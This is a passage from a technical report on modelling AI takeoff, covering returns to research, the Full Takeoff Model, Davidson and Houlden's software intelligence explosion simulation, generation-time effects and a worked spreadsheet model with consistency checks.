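The data on research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu had one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant by assumption, and they admit that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that nine times as much went to experiments as to final training runs at OpenAI that year. The two sources may define the categories differently. An error in the size of the ratio would not matter if the ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

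Later papers have not settled the question. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed because it is unclear whether experiments need to grow in step with the largest training runs. Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive. Their own test of today's feedback does not require σ, but calculating the effect of 100 times more labour in a takeoff model does.

Cobb-Douglas with equal weights is a reasonable starting point, provided the modeller also runs the model with σ at 0.5 and at 2.58.

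### Software gains that need large computers

The size of experiments matters for another reason. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of this gain by removing improvements from a small model one at a time and measuring how much more compute it then needed.

Most individual changes gave less than a factor of 2 improvement. Multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 21.7, but the combined improvement was only a factor of 7.9. With improvements from other studies included, the total for small models was still below a factor of 100.

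Much of the missing gain seems to appear only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced, at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. By extrapolating such trends to the computers of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that gain came from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

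This is a long extrapolation, since the largest model they trained had 29 million parameters and frontier models have many thousands of times more. If the result holds, though, it strengthens the case for a lower r when compute is fixed. The software loop falls below the threshold if more than 17 per cent of past progress came from scale with an r of 1.2, or more than 47 per cent with an r of 1.89.

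The result is consistent with software continuing to improve after compute stops growing. A company that already owns a huge cluster would get the full benefit of a new design as soon as it found one, but finding it is harder because a small test can make an important idea look minor. This supports Whitfill and Wu's second version, in which experiments have to keep up with the frontier. However, Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's growing advantage with very small models by testing several sizes and comparing the slopes, a method AI researchers could also use.

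Scale-dependence also matters more for some questions than for others. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which studies how developers with small computing budgets catch up with the leaders, says that including scale-dependent progress would not change its results. Cunningham and colleagues, citing Gundlach and colleagues, list a shortage of training compute as a possible bottleneck. In a takeoff model, the simplest test is to reduce r in the runs where hardware is held constant.

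### The Full Takeoff Model

The models so far take hardware growth as an input from outside the feedback loop. Tom Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model was an early attempt to calculate it within the loop. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, it has three CES production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, human labour and effective compute.

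At each time step, the program calculates what the economy and the two research sectors produce. These results determine how much capital and compute the next step starts with, how efficient chips and software are, and how large a training run somebody can afford. The largest training run so far determines which tasks AI can do. This creates three loops:

- AI raises economic output, which pays for more chips and bigger training runs.
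- AI does hardware research, which makes chips better.
- AI does software research, which makes every chip more productive.

The model also includes a "wake-up" date, when investors notice AI's economic potential and begin to spend much more.

Davidson measured takeoff from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks in the economy to AI that could automate all of them. His takeoff therefore ends at a form of AGI, whereas takeoff in this report begins at AGI. The length of Davidson's takeoff depends mainly on the "effective FLOP gap", the factor by which effective training compute has to grow between its start and end. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation.) Ho and colleagues' figures imply that effective compute grows 26-fold a year. At that rate, a gap of 10,000 would take 2.8 years to close.

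The crossing took about three years with Davidson's best guesses as inputs. A Monte Carlo run, which draws the inputs at random from stated ranges, gave a median crossing time of 3.6 years and a median AGI date of 2045.

The main criticism is that the model makes automation depend on effective compute alone. In the model, an AI can do a task once its training run passes a threshold, even if nobody has suitable data or a way to check the work. Nobody could measure the thresholds in 2023, so Davidson had to guess both the requirement for AGI and the gap between it and the lower thresholds. The model also leaves out the scale-dependence that Gundlach and colleagues later found.

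Epoch AI's GATE model, from 2025, kept the link from effective compute to automated tasks but replaced the user-set spending rules in Davidson's model with investors who look ahead. They choose how much to spend on chips and research based on the returns they expect, so spending responds to the prospect of automation before it arrives. The results therefore depend on investors having good foresight and being able to raise the money.

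### When combined loops explode

Several feedback loops can together produce an explosion even if none of them could alone. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derive a general condition for this. Growth becomes explosive if the loops' combined strength outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. Some loops run between research sectors, as when better software helps design chips and better chips help improve software. Others run through the economy, where higher output pays for more research.

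Two sectors are enough to show how this works. Let m_S be the exponent for software's effect on its own progress, and m_H the same for hardware. Both are below 1, so neither sector can sustain an acceleration alone. Let x be the percentage by which software progress speeds up when hardware improves by 1 per cent, and y the percentage by which hardware progress speeds up when software improves by 1 per cent. The two together explode if

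x × y > (1 − m_S) × (1 − m_H)

With m_S = 0.9, m_H = 0.6, x = 0.3 and y = 0.2, the left side is 0.06 and the right side is 0.04, so the condition holds. If either link between the sectors is missing, the left side is zero and the condition fails. With more sectors, the modeller puts the exponents in a matrix and checks whether its largest eigenvalue, a measure of overall feedback, exceeds 1.

The explosion can be slow even when the condition is met. In this example, if software starts out doubling every year and hardware every 2.3 years, it takes about 50 years to reach infinity.

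Davidson and colleagues get a much faster result from a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. The simulation reaches infinity within six years of AI fully automating software research, if AI also automates 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. Tasks that AI cannot yet do don't prevent this, provided automation spreads fast enough.

Cunningham and colleagues apply the same theory to a single AI system and add up the strengths of three channels, which must total more than 1. The first is the software loop. In the second, AI's earnings pay for more training compute and data, and in the third they pay for more AI researchers and experiments. Their rough figures of 9 per cent per index point, against a threshold of 15 per cent, give the software loop a strength of 0.6, so the two economic channels would have to supply more than 0.4.

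Suppose all of that came through training compute, and that extra training compute raises capability as much as an equal gain in software efficiency. Each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would then have to raise output by about 6 per cent (0.4/6.5). Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, so output would have grown more than tenfold between those two models. The world economy has grown far less than that, although including the third channel would lower the required increase per point.

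A single company's revenue can grow that fast. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's was growing about tenfold a year in 2025 and then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. Some of this growth came from wider adoption of AI, part of which would have happened without better models. The company can turn revenue into compute at this rate only while other users have chips to give up. After that, growth depends on new factories and power plants. Cunningham and colleagues expect the loops through the wider economy to be slower than the software loop.

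## Setting how long takeoff lasts

The returns to research (r) determine whether progress speeds up after AGI, but the length of the takeoff also depends on four other choices: how much faster research goes when AI first takes it over, how far software can improve before it reaches a ceiling, how long each cycle of the feedback loop takes, and how far past AGI to place superintelligence. With the same r, defensible choices can give a takeoff of one month or almost nine years.

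### The Davidson and Houlden model

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates several of these numbers. In its scenario, an AI company has just replaced every human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company doesn't pause the work to understand it or check its safety, and it gets no more computing power.

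Software then improves according to Jones's equation, with AI labour (L) and compute for experiments (C) combined in the Cobb-Douglas form:

dS/dt = a × (L^α × C^(1−α))^λ × S^(1−β)

C is constant and L rises in proportion to S, so each doubling of software takes 2^(β−λα) times as long as the last. Davidson and Houlden write p for λα and r for λα/β, which gives

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

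Their r already accounts for the fixed supply of compute, so it is smaller than λ/β. With their central values (λ = 0.6, α = 0.5, β = 0.25), λ/β is 2.4 but their r is 1.2. Progress still accelerates when r is above 1.

To include a ceiling, they lower r by the same amount at every doubling until it reaches zero. The simulation repeats four lines:

- time = time + D
- S = 2 × S
- D = D × 2^(p(1/r − 1))
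- r = r − r₀/N

D is the doubling time, r₀ is the starting value of r, and N is the number of doublings between AGI and the ceiling. D starts at three months divided by the initial speed-up.

The three-month doubling time is easy to misuse because it applies to software measured in units of AI labour, not to training efficiency. Epoch AI estimated that training efficiency doubled every eight or nine months, and Davidson and Houlden shorten this to six to include post-training. They then halve it to three because doubling training efficiency lets a company train a smarter model, which they guess is as useful as doubling the number of copies twice. One doubling in their simulation is therefore about half a doubling of training efficiency.

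### Choosing the inputs

Davidson and Houlden draw four inputs at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up (u) | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Labour-adjusted exponent (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The initial speed-up is the pace just after AI takes over divided by the pace from 2020 to 2024. One estimate comes from the model. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and having each of them think 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5. The second exponent is higher because faster thinking does not cause the duplication that extra researchers do. The combined speed-up is about 15.

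Other estimates come from AI researchers. In interviews for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, from the research group Forethought, they considered how much sooner ten years of normal progress would arrive in an imagined scenario. Davidson and Houlden, whose paper Forethought also published, report survey-based speed-ups of 10, 21 and 28, depending on the question. They chose a lower median, 8, because weaker AI systems will have made some of the easy improvements before full automation.

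A modeller who starts from today's pace needs a smaller speed-up. If AI research already moves at twice its historical rate, as METR estimated for Anthropic, an eightfold speed-up over that historical rate is a fourfold speed-up over today's.

If labour and compute are complements, the pace also has a maximum. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a ρ of −0.2 in an illustration. With that value and equal weights on both inputs, the maximum is 32 times the starting pace. A company that sped up eightfold on the first day could then speed up by at most another factor of four.

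The median r comes from a chain of adjustments to an estimate for computer vision:

| Step | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Doublings of training efficiency for each doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Post-training brings further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| The largest computers stop growing | 1.7 |
| Improvements get harder to find before AGI arrives | 1.2 |

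Several of these steps are guesses, and the result is close enough to 1 that any of them matters. For example, without the adjustment for post-training, the result is about 0.8 and progress slows down after AGI.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that losing the software gains that depend on ever-larger computers could halve r. The chain already includes a similar cut, from 3 to 1.7, so halving the final 1.2 would double-count much of that effect.

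The value of p depends on how well AI researchers can work in parallel. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that models have neglected the difficulty of dividing up research and recombining the results. A modeller who finds this convincing can use a lower p, which makes both acceleration and deceleration more gradual.

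### How far away is the ceiling?

Davidson and Houlden estimate the ceiling on software improvement by comparing AI with human learning. They assume that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations and that training the first AGI takes 10^28. Software could then improve by about four orders of magnitude before it learns as efficiently as a person. They use a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

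They then list ways to do better than the brain, the biggest of which is more data. Under the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, a language model should be trained on about 20 pieces of data for every parameter. A brain has around 10^14 synapses but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, at one a second. If the same laws applied to brains, better-balanced training could reduce the computing needed by four or five orders of magnitude. Other possible gains include higher-quality data (3 to 300 times), freedom from the brain's physical constraints (3 to 100 times) and better coordination between AIs (3 to 10 times).

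The gains on the list multiply to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden cut the top figure to 10, partly because some gains may overlap. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude needed to match human learning gives a total of 6 to 16. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they treat each order of magnitude as one year of progress.

They acknowledge that this is the weakest of the four inputs. The largest historical gain they mention is a hundredfold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2, but even their low estimate requires a millionfold gain.

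### How much progress fits into a year

With inputs drawn from these ranges, the simulation produces at least three years of progress within one year in 57 per cent of runs, and at least ten years of progress in 18 per cent. It produces the same amounts within four months in 41 and 12 per cent of runs. Davidson and Houlden round the one-year results to 60 and 20 per cent and advise against taking more than one significant figure seriously.

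"Three years of progress" includes the usual contributions of both software and compute, each of which is assumed to have supplied half of recent progress. Since compute is constant in the simulation, software has to make up for it with six years' worth of software progress, or 24 doublings at three months each. By the same conversion, the median ceiling is 88 doublings away.

With the median inputs, the four lines give about 35 doublings in the first year, or almost four and a half years of overall progress. But r falls below 1 after 15 doublings, less than five months after AGI. At its fastest, progress is 10.7 times the pace before AGI, only a third faster than on the first day. In this run, the jump when AI takes over adds far more speed than the acceleration afterwards.

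A takeoff can be fast even if r is below 1. In *Speed-up calculator*, Davidson considers a case where progress never becomes self-sustaining but compute keeps growing. With his best-guess inputs, automation makes software progress 3.3 times as fast and overall progress 2.1 times as fast. Part of the gain comes from the ordinary growth of compute, which adds AI researchers. Better software multiplies their effect by 1/(1 − r), so at r = 0.5 the feedback would double the pace without making it accelerate indefinitely.

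Davidson and Houlden also tested a gradual start, in which AI's boost to research began at 10 per cent and grew over five years, while compute increased 4,096-fold. Because this simulation started earlier, they raised the median r to 1.7 and the median distance to the ceiling to 14 years. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rose from 17 per cent in the comparison run to 32 per cent. They think the more generous inputs probably caused the increase, so the result is weak evidence that a gradual start makes a takeoff more dramatic.

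They also caution that assuming constant compute makes the estimate conservative, while leaving out safety or legal pauses makes it aggressive. The smooth curve omits the possibility that AI finds a radically better approach, or that the current approach stops working soon after AGI.

### Placing superintelligence

The same curve gives very different durations depending on what the modeller counts as the end of takeoff. The table uses the median values of r, p and the ceiling.

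| Initial speed-up | Months to 1.5 years of progress (12 doublings) | Months to 3 years (24 doublings) | Months to 6 years (48 doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.5 | 29.4 | 105.7 |
| 8 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 26.4 |
| 32 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 6.6 |

Multiplying the initial speed-up by some factor divides every duration by the same factor. Doubling the distance from three to six years of progress makes the takeoff 3.6 times as long, because progress slows considerably as it nears the ceiling.

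The ceiling has less effect on nearer targets. At a speed-up of 8, lowering the ceiling from 88 doublings away to 48 increases the time needed for three years of progress from 7.3 to 9.3 months. But six years of progress is then at the ceiling itself, where improvement stops.

As a rough illustration, Davidson and Houlden use estimates by Ryan Greenblatt to suggest that six years of progress could take a company from 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, to 30 million, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person. The gap in ability between each new AI and the top human expert would be about three times the gap between that expert and a median one.

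That is a reasonable candidate for superintelligence in AI research, and it is close to where they place the *AI 2027* forecast's superintelligent AI researcher. The forecast's median time to reach this point was eight months, compared with 26 in the table. They estimate that their own model gives about a 20 per cent chance of an explosion faster than the *AI 2027* median.

To represent superintelligence across almost all intellectual work, the model needs a more distant threshold or an extra delay. The delay could be based on a guess in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* that, in competitive industries, AI would learn to do most work within a year after the software explosion, once it had access to data from those jobs.

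### Why a minimum loop time rules out infinity

With r constant above 1 and no ceiling, software becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord proves that this can't happen if every trip round the feedback loop takes at least some minimum time. The proof only requires counting the loops:

1. Suppose that no loop takes less than a month. At most 12 can finish in a year, and only a finite number can finish before any given date.
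2. Each loop adds a finite amount to capability. A finite number of finite gains has a finite total, so capability is finite at every date.
3. Now let the loops get shorter, lasting 1, ½, ⅓, ¼… months. Their total length still passes every limit, because ⅓ + ¼ is more than ½, the next four loops together also take more than ½ a month, and so on. Only a finite number can finish before any date, so capability remains finite.
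4. If the loops instead last 1, ½, ¼, ⅛… months, they add up to two months. Infinitely many finish in that time, and capability becomes infinite even if each loop adds only the same small amount.

Capability therefore reaches infinity in finite time only if the gains add up to infinity while the loop times add up to a finite total. If the loop times shrink too slowly, their total is infinite, and bigger gains can't make up for that.

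Capability can still grow faster than any exponential. Suppose each loop takes a month and squares capability, which starts at 2. Capability reaches 65,536 after four months and has more than 300 digits after ten.

Ord compares two extreme cases that show how little the theorem reveals about the early months. The case that never reaches infinity is much more worrying in the first year. Its loops last 1, ½, ⅓… months, and each multiplies capability A by 2^A. Starting from 1, capability has more than 600 digits after four loops, or just over two months. In the other case, the nth loop lasts 1/n^1.01 months and adds only 1/n to capability. Capability is about 3 after two months but becomes infinite in a little over eight years.

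Ord thinks it very unlikely that loop times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops are already short, since an AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds. But these tools are a small part of what makes AI better at research, so the gains would probably run out quickly if the AI itself stayed the same. Designing better pre-training takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades.

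If the generation time has a floor, he finds the following sequence plausible:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at its usual speed.
2. AI takes over more of the work and shortens the generation time, so growth becomes faster than exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its floor. Growth is exponential again but much faster than before.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

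Suppose the first generation takes six months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. If every generation doubles software efficiency, the pace rises from two doublings a year to 12 over about 50 months and then stays there. Without the minimum, software efficiency would become infinite after 60 months.

The constant pace at the end depends on each generation bringing the same percentage gain. If each generation adds a fixed amount instead, growth becomes linear.

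### Adding a generation time to the model

The four-line simulation lets every software improvement help with research immediately. A simple way to add a delay is to keep the AI workforce constant until the next model is ready:

1. Hold AI labour at the level that the latest finished model provides.
2. Run the research for one generation time. Because labour is constant, each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the last.
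3. Release the new model, raise AI labour to match its software efficiency, and start again.

If a generation lasts T months and starts with a doubling time of d, it produces

log₂(1 + (T/d) × (2^β − 1)) / β

doublings. After n doublings in total, the next generation starts with d = (3/u) × 2^((β−p)n).

With u = 8, p = 0.3, β = 0.25 and no ceiling, three-month generations produce 5.3, 6.0, 6.8 and 7.8 doublings, about 26 in the first year. The version without a delay reaches 24 doublings in about six months and becomes infinite after 11 months. With a delay, a finished model with at least 24 doublings arrives after eight months if generations last one month, after 12 months if they last three, and after 27 months if they last nine.

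To let generations get shorter, the program can reduce T after each release, down to a chosen minimum. Setting a minimum doubling time instead would be a mistake, because it would limit growth to a fixed exponential. In the three-month example, the generation time is constant, but each generation still produces more doublings than the last.

### What three-month training runs imply

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines retraining in two ways. The first assumes that training runs get shorter as research speeds up. A company can use a doubling of training efficiency to train an equally good model in half the time, instead of a better model in the same time. If progress would otherwise become twice as fast after five software doublings, it now takes six, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer.

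In the four-line simulation, this means replacing the exponent x = p(1/r − 1) with x/(1 + |x|). Davidson and Houlden found that this had almost no effect on their results. The change makes acceleration more gradual, but it also softens the later slowdown, when training runs can become longer again.

The second approach uses a spreadsheet in which AGI arrives suddenly, when training runs still take a long time. Half the compute then goes to research and half to continual retraining. Software progress starts at about ten times the recent pace, and the table shows how many months pass before software becomes infinite.

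| Doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | First training run of 30 days | First training run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | – | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

If the first training run takes 100 days, retraining makes the explosion about three times as long. Forethought concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely if training runs still take three months when AGI arrives, unless there are large gains from post-training or from making AI cheaper to run. Neither requires training a new model from scratch.

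Epoch AI estimates that training runs have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020 and will reach about nine months around 2027. Runs longer than that are probably not worthwhile, because a company that started later could use better methods and chips. Epoch AI's central estimate of this limit, 8.6 months, is one divided by the combined continuous growth rate of software (3 times a year) and hardware (1.35 times a year). By the same calculation, if software improved eight times as fast, the longest worthwhile run would be about six weeks. Companies would therefore have a strong reason to shorten training during a takeoff.

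A generation usually takes longer than its training run. Denain and Wu (2026) point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that companies first run experiments at several scales, generate synthetic data and train models they never release. In early 2025, training took about three months, but frontier models came out one or two years apart. Some of this work can overlap, so the right value for T lies between the length of the training run and the gap between releases. Ord suggests requiring companies to report their generation times, which would make T much easier to estimate.

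A shortage of good data could slow every generation. Once AI is better than human experts, it can no longer learn the next step from their work. It would also have to learn newly invented methods without the millions of human-written examples that exist for current ones. Forethought would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the length of a software explosion. A modeller can simulate a slowdown of that size by doubling every doubling time while leaving r unchanged.

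### Working backwards from a target

Sometimes the user starts with a duration and wants to know what it would require. If r is constant and there is no generation time, the takeoff lasts

duration = (D/u) × (1 − q^n) / (1 − q), where q = 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Here D is the doubling time before AGI and n is the number of doublings from AGI to superintelligence. If r is exactly 1, the duration is nD/u.

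Solving for the initial speed-up only requires swapping u and the duration. To solve for r, the program first tries values of q until the formula gives the target duration, then calculates

r = 1 / (1 + log₂(q)/p)

The table uses D = 3 months, n = 24 and p = 0.3.

| Target duration | r needed if u = 8 | u needed if r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.90 | 4.1 |
| 9 months | 1.00 | 5.5 |
| 6 months | 1.23 | 8.3 |
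| 4 months | 1.69 | 12.4 |
| 3 months | 2.56 | 16.6 |
| 1 month | impossible | 49.7 |

A one-year takeoff does not require progress to accelerate, and if the initial speed-up, u, is 8, progress could even slow down slightly. With u at 8, no value of r makes the takeoff shorter than about two months. Raising r shortens each doubling relative to the one before, but with p at 0.3 each still takes at least 81 per cent as long as its predecessor. A one-month takeoff needs a larger u, and at r = 1.2 it would have to be well above the top of Davidson and Houlden's range.

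The program should also compare its answer with the generation time. In the three-month takeoff with u = 8 and r = 2.56, the last doubling takes about 15 hours. No company could train a new frontier model from scratch in that time, so the improvements would have to apply to an existing model. If the user thinks each doubling needs a new training run, the program should solve for u or r using the version with generations. That version has no simple formula, but the program can run it repeatedly, raising or lowering the unknown input until the takeoff has the right length.

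## Building and running a complete small model

The formulas so far fit into a spreadsheet with eight inputs and about 20 rows. In stage one, effective compute grows steadily until it crosses the AGI threshold. In stage two, AI does the research and software efficiency doubles repeatedly, as in Davidson and Houlden's simulation.

A model this small leaves out a lot, but larger models don't always do better. METR built a simplified version of the AI Futures Model with eight parameters instead of the original's 33. Building it and writing it up took about 15 hours, and METR found the original's conclusions fairly robust to the simplification.

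### The inputs

The values in this table are illustrative. The speed-up and the two exponents are Davidson and Houlden's medians, and the three distances are round numbers that keep the arithmetic easy.

| Cell | Input | Value |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | Gap to AGI, in doublings of effective compute | 10 |
| B2 | Software doubling time before AGI, in months | 3 |
| B3 | Hardware doublings a month | 0.138 |
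| B4 | Initial speed-up (u) | 8 |
| B5 | Labour-adjusted exponent (p) | 0.3 |
| B6 | Returns to research at AGI (r) | 1.2 |
| B7 | Doublings from AGI to superintelligence (n) | 20 |
| B8 | Doublings from AGI to the software ceiling | 1,000,000,000 (none) or 36 |

The hardware figure is half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2-fold, which is somewhat faster than the 2.5-fold yearly growth Epoch AI estimates for the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter.

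Twenty doublings is a low bar for superintelligence. By Davidson and Houlden's conversion, it equals two and a half years of overall AI progress at recent rates, while they roughly pictured a superintelligent AI researcher as six years of such progress away.

### Stage one: reaching AGI

Before AGI, software doubles once every three months and hardware once every 7.2 months. Together they add 0.472 doublings of effective compute a month, so

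months to AGI = 10 / (1/3 + 0.138) = 21.2

If the simulation starts in January 2027, AGI arrives in October 2028. This date only illustrates the calculation, because nothing supports a gap of exactly ten doublings.

The gap has to be in the same units as the three-month doubling time, which measures software in AI labour. If the modeller has estimated the gap in training compute, the model should instead use Davidson and Houlden's six-month doubling time for training efficiency. The same ten doublings then take 32.8 months, and AGI arrives almost a year later.

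The spreadsheet's sudden switch at the threshold, which makes software progress eight times as fast at once, is also unrealistic. In METR's small model, the share of research tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Across the range of slopes METR uses, going from 50 to 99 per cent of tasks takes between a thousandfold and a 240-million-fold increase in effective compute. AI would speed up research throughout that increase, bringing AGI forward and using up some of the easier improvements.

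### Stage two: from AGI to superintelligence

The whole model in pseudocode is:

```
AGI_month = gap / (1/old_doubling + hardware)

month  = AGI_month
length = old_doubling / u
r      = r_start

repeat n times:
    month  = month + length
    length = length × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))
    r      = r − r_start / ceiling

takeoff = month − AGI_month
```

Each row of the spreadsheet is one doubling. The first doubling goes in row 11, and you can copy the formulas for row 12 down as far as needed.

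| Column | Row 11 | Row 12 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| A: number of the doubling | `1` | `=A11+1` |
| B: returns to research | `=B6` | `=B11-B$6/B$8` |
| C: length in months | `=B2/B4` | `=C11*2^(B$5*(1/B11-1))` |
| D: months since AGI | `=C11` | `=D11+C12` |

Without a ceiling, r stays at 1.2 and the single formula given earlier applies:

takeoff = D₀ × (1 − qⁿ) / (1 − q), where q = 2^(p(1/r − 1))

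D₀ is the length of the first doubling after AGI, which is 3/8 or 0.375 months. The exponent in q is 0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1), or −0.05, so q is 0.966. After 20 doublings the exponent has added up to −1, which means that qⁿ is exactly one half. The takeoff therefore lasts

0.375 × 0.5 / 0.0341 ≈ 5.5 months

With AGI in October 2028, superintelligence follows in March 2029.

At the old pace, 20 doublings would have taken five years. Most of the reduction comes from the initial speed-up. If software kept doubling every 0.375 months, the takeoff would last 7.5 months, so the feedback after AGI shortens it by only two months.

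The last of the 20 doublings takes about six days, so the 5.5 months leave no time for training new models from scratch. With the three-month generations described earlier, a finished model passes the threshold after 12 months.

### Adding a ceiling

Entering 36 in B8 makes r fall by 1/30 with every doubling, from 1.2 at AGI to zero at the ceiling. The single formula no longer works because q keeps changing, but the row-by-row calculation still does. Takeoff now lasts 8.1 months.

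| Doubling | Software, relative to AGI | Length, no ceiling | Months since AGI, no ceiling | r before this doubling, with ceiling | Length, with ceiling | Months since AGI, with ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.375 | 0.38 | 1.20 | 0.375 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.326 | 1.75 | 1.07 | 0.337 | 1.77 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.275 | 3.22 | 0.90 | 0.337 | 3.43 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 0.231 | 4.46 | 0.73 | 0.417 | 5.31 |
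| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.194 | 5.50 | 0.57 | 0.707 | 8.12 |

After ten doublings the two versions are only six days apart, so someone watching the first three months of this takeoff could hardly tell whether a ceiling was near. Almost all of the difference arises in the last ten doublings. With the ceiling, r reaches 1 after six doublings, and the seventh and eighth are the shortest, at about ten days each. Progress is then 9.1 times as fast as before AGI, but by the 20th doubling it is only 4.2 times as fast.

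A ceiling 36 doublings away is closer than any in Davidson and Houlden's range, which starts at 48. With their median of 88, the takeoff would last 6.1 months.

They also warn that the rule for lowering r could easily be very wrong in either direction. Returns might drop well before the ceiling if further gains need enormous experiments that nobody can run. Or they might stay near their starting value until software is within a factor of ten of the ceiling. In that case r would still be 1.2 at the 20th doubling, and the takeoff would last 5.5 months with the ceiling at the same distance. Anyone who reports the 8.1 months should therefore state the rule as well as the distance.

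The rows should stop at the ceiling. The 36th doubling takes about 8,600 years, which in this model amounts to a halt, and a few rows later the spreadsheet divides by zero.

### Adding hardware

So far, stage two has assumed a fixed stock of chips. A new column can add hardware growth by multiplying the months since AGI by 0.138 to give the number of doublings. Over the 5.5 months of the base case, the stock grows by about 0.8 of a doubling, or 70 per cent.

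If superintelligence means 20 doublings of effective compute, those hardware doublings count towards the total, so slightly fewer have to come from software. This shortens the takeoff by about four days, from 5.5 months to 5.4. Hardware growth helps more when software improves slowly. With the ceiling at 36, the same hardware growth shortens the takeoff by about three weeks, to 7.4 months.

In this version, the new chips raise effective compute but don't speed up research. In reality, they would also run more AI researchers and more experiments. We can estimate this missing effect with Davidson and Houlden's equations. With their central values, doubling the compute for experiments makes software progress 2^0.3 times as fast, or 23 per cent faster. Doubling the number of AI researchers as well makes it 2^0.6 times as fast, or 52 per cent faster.

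To include the second effect, the modeller divides the length of each doubling by 2^(0.6 × hardware doublings so far).

| What new chips do | Months to 20 doublings of effective compute, no ceiling |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because there are none | 5.5 |
| Count towards the threshold only | 5.4 |
| Also run experiments | 5.0 |
| Also run experiments and AI researchers | 4.7 |

The simple version omits an effect nearly five times as large as the one it includes. The omitted effect is still less than a month, because hardware doesn't grow much during a takeoff this short.

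Even the last row omits an effect included in Davidson's speed-up calculator, where more training compute also makes each AI researcher more productive. The spreadsheet also has a single stock of chips, while Cunningham and colleagues split theirs three ways. r might need to change too, since Davidson and Houlden lowered their estimate to 1.2 partly because they assumed that compute would stop growing.

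### Checking the arithmetic

A spreadsheet can contain a serious mistake and still produce a plausible curve. The best way to catch such mistakes is to enter values for which the answer is already known. Each of these tests starts from the base case and changes only the inputs listed.

| Change | Correct result |
|---|---|
| u = 1, p = 0 | Every doubling takes 3 months, and 20 take 60 months |
| r = 1 | Every doubling takes 0.375 months, and 20 take 7.5 months |
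| Old doubling time 4.5 months, u = 1, p = 1.40, r = 1.386, n = 9 | 17.3 months |
| Ceiling at 88, n = 24 | 7.3 months |

The first test is to run the model with the feedback switched off, which should reproduce the old trend exactly. This checks the spreadsheet, not the theory behind it. The old trend depended on companies adding staff and chips every year. If both were frozen, Jones's equation would make each doubling take 19 per cent longer than the last (a factor of 2^β, where β = p/r = 0.25).

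The rows work when r = 1, but the single formula gives zero divided by zero, so a program needs the separate rule n × D₀ for that case.

The third test reproduces the calculation by Chan and colleagues, who round the answer to 17 months. If someone types 1 − 1/r instead of 1/r − 1, the first two tests still give the right answers, because the exponent is zero either way, but the third gives about 150 months.

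The last test uses Davidson and Houlden's median ceiling and checks that r is falling at the right rate.

### Halving the time step

The spreadsheet moves forward one doubling at a time. Many programs instead move forward by a fixed amount of time, which makes it easier to draw a monthly chart or change the hardware growth rate partway through. At each step, such a program calculates the current pace and adds the progress that pace would produce by the next step. When progress is speeding up, this slightly underestimates each step's progress, so the simulated takeoff happens too late.

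To find out how much this matters, the modeller can halve the step and run the program again. For the base case without a ceiling, the results are:

| Time step | Months to 20 doublings |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 5.73 |
| Half a month | 5.58 |
| Shrinking towards zero | 5.41 |

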